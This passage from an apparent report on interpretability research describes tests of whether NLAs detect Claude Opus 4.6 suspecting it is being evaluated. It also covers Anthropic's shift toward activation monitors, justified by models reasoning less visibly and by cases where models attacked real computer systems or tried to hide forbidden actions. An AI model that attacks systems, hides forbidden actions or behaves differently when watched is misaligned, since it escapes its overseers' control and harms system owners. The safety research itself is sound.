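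Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can detect that Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being evaluated. The NLAs' descriptions mentioned evaluations more often when they added a vector that increased this suspicion, and less often when they steered the model the other way. This supports using NLAs to compare situations, but the frequency of these mentions is not the probability that the model believes it is being evaluated.

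### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team produced much of the early work on SAEs in pursuit of its main aim at the time, which was to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from this aim. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

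Lindsey attributes the shift largely to the needs of current safety work. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and it becomes more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
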